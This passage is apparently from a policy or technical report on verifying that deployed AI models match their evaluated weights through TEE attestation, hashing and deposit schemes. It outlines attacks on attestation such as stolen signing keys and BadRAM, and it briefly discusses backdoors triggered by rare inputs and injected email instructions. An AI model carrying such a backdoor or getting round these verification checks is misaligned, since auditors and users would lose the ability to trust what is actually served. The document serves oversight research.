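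Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted is in beta, according to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that software on the customer's side checks the evidence before sending any data. On AMD processors, the software sends a new random number each time it fetches an encryption key. On Intel processors, it accepts a signed token from Intel that expires within minutes. According to Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, the measurements cover each stage of startup, and customers can compare them with approved values in a public log. The weights might be part of a measured component, but the documents don't list them. A successful check therefore shows that the approved software is running, but doesn't clearly show which checkpoint it has loaded.

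Both companies mainly protect customers' data. The added delay can be small. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) found that running a chatbot inside an attested H100 added negligible delay for models of about 32 billion weights or more. For a smaller Llama model, *OpenPcc* (2026) reports that encryption and attestation added less than 10% to the GPU's computing time per request, not counting the overhead of the TEE itself.

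### Closed models in late 2026

Some closed models already run on attested servers, but the published evidence doesn't connect them to a safety evaluation. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models for features on users' devices. Each server checks the others before exchanging data, and Google publishes hashes of the service's programs before the programs are used. The document doesn't mention hashes of the weights. At the time, the servers' attestations were checked against Google's internal records, and Google planned to let outside experts inspect the evidence.

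Apple has a similar service, Private Cloud Compute, which it extended to Google's data centres in June 2026. Apple's new models use technology from Gemini, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple publishes the service's programs for inspection, and its devices connect only to software that Apple has approved. Its announcement doesn't mention publishing hashes of the weights or linking them to safety tests. InfoQ (2026) reported that the Google Cloud version would be in preview through the summer and that an updated security guide was due later in the year.

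Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a third service, in which the user's phone compares the TEE's measurements with a record held by another company. Meta began offering a private chatbot on this system in May 2026, and TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reported that the chatbot was still rolling out in August.

Anthropic has described its work on running models in TEEs as early research and said it was too soon to predict what features might follow. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to offer the public an attested version of its main models, so customers can't yet use attestation to confirm that Claude or GPT-6 has the same weights as the version described in its system card.

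### Attacks and reliance on the chip maker

The provider often owns the machine or can pay someone for access to it, so attestation has to withstand attacks by the company being checked. An attacker who extracts a processor's signing key could sign a report for the evaluated weights while running something else. BadRAM, an attack published in 2025 that Schnabl and colleagues cite, makes two memory addresses point to the same location, so an attacker can use one address to access memory that the trusted execution environment reaches through the other.

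Chantasantitam and colleagues used mathematical software to verify that an attacker who controls the operating system and network can't forge their system's statements. But their analysis assumes the hardware is sound, so it excludes attackers who intercept signals between the processor and its memory, swap the GPU, or infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Cohere's *Security Model* also lists side effects and deep physical access as remaining risks.

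Updates can fix some weaknesses if clients reject machines that lack them. According to Trail of Bits, WhatsApp's client identifies a processor's security patches from a certificate signed by AMD, which compromised firmware can't forge. Clients can also accept only listed machines. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware in its service, so a key stolen from an unlisted machine should be useless.

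More protection would require stronger hardware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss adding a secure processor to each AI chip, with a casing that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Even without an attack, customers must trust Intel, AMD or NVIDIA to protect their keys and write sound firmware, some of which outsiders can't inspect. For components that could leak users' data, Apple requires evidence from at least two independent companies. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so each reader can choose which attestation to trust. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could expose the model or the test questions.

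### Changing parts and many processors

A provider could attest to the correct weights and still alter the service by adding a filter in front of them. End-to-end encryption makes this harder because software outside the TEE can't read the request, so the provider has to run the filter inside a TEE, where the processor can measure it. The same applies to a router or a fallback model like Fable 5.1's. The client has to check the measurements of every TEE that may handle the request.

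Measuring a program helps only if someone knows what the program does. The measured software could forward half of all requests to a cheaper model, and its hash would still match. Cohere publishes its code so that others can rebuild it and compare the measurements. A company that keeps its code secret could let an auditor inspect it and approve the resulting hash.

Retrieved documents are harder to approve in advance because they may change every hour. The provider can instead hash the complete input to each answer, including the documents and system prompt, as Chantasantitam and colleagues do with a conversation's history. An investigator who later obtains the text can then confirm that the model received it, but the customer can't judge the documents from a hash.

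Large models are also harder to attest because they run on many processors at once. According to Cohere's *Supported Models*, every model in its encrypted service runs on a single H100 GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues also assume that the weights fit on one GPU. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting on verifying AI systems, concludes that current TEEs are generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Google's service spreads its work over many attested machines, but the user's device directly checks only the first machine and relies on it to have checked the others.

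Hashing a new version is relatively quick. Tinfoil took 13 minutes and 25 seconds to prepare the 554-gigabyte model Kimi K2, and about four minutes for gpt-oss-120b. Checking the blocks makes a model take up to about 80% longer to load from disk, but it doesn't slow the model's answers afterward.

Approving the new version takes longer. Anthropic changed one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards within two days of launch, and a client that accepted only the original measurements would have stopped working. If the provider can approve its own updates, customers keep their service but learn only that the provider approved the current version. A public log of approved measurements at least keeps the provider from changing the measured parts secretly, because clients reject any version that isn't in the log.

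### Identity and behaviour

A matching hash shows that two sets of weights are identical, but not how they will behave in conditions that the auditors never tested. Suppose auditors test a model only as a chatbot, and the provider later connects it to a company's email. The weights still match, but the auditors never tested whether the model will obey a malicious instruction hidden in a message. The evaluated weights may also contain a *backdoor*, harmful behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. Tests that don't use the trigger won't reveal the backdoor, and every copy that passes the hash check will contain it. Tan and colleagues warn that integrity checks can't rule out this kind of flaw.

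A hash check can fail even when the provider has made only a harmless change. Moving one weight among billions from 0.01250 to 0.01251 would almost never change an answer, but the hash would no longer match. Saving the same weights in another file format can also change the file's hash. After any mismatch, the auditor has to compare the weights or test the new version.

### Depositing the evaluated weights

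A hash can identify the evaluated weights but can't recreate them. If the provider deletes the model and researchers then discover a new way around its safeguards, nobody can test whether the evaluated version was vulnerable. The developer could deposit an exact copy with an independent body, much as plant authorities store seed from the original examination. When the copy arrives, the body would check its hash against the one in the evaluation report, and store the rest of the served system with it.

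The developer could agree to publish the deposited weights later, for example once public models matched them on every risk the developer tracks. Anyone could then recompute the hash and repeat the evaluation. Until then, the deposit would be another copy that somebody might steal.

Encryption would reduce that risk. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a system for running closed models on other companies' machines. The weights stay encrypted until the hardware and software pass attestation. A separate service then releases the key to the TEE. An independent body could store weights in the same way and run new tests without its staff seeing the weights. This would still depend on the TEE's security, and the developer or another trusted party would have to keep the key available.

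Governments might want similar evidence about one another's models. Scher and Thiergart proposed running the same code and weights in a TEE during evaluation and deployment, using only software that both sides have approved. They expected simple versions to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist a well-funded state. Most of the verification methods in their study would need years of research, but they argued that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology.
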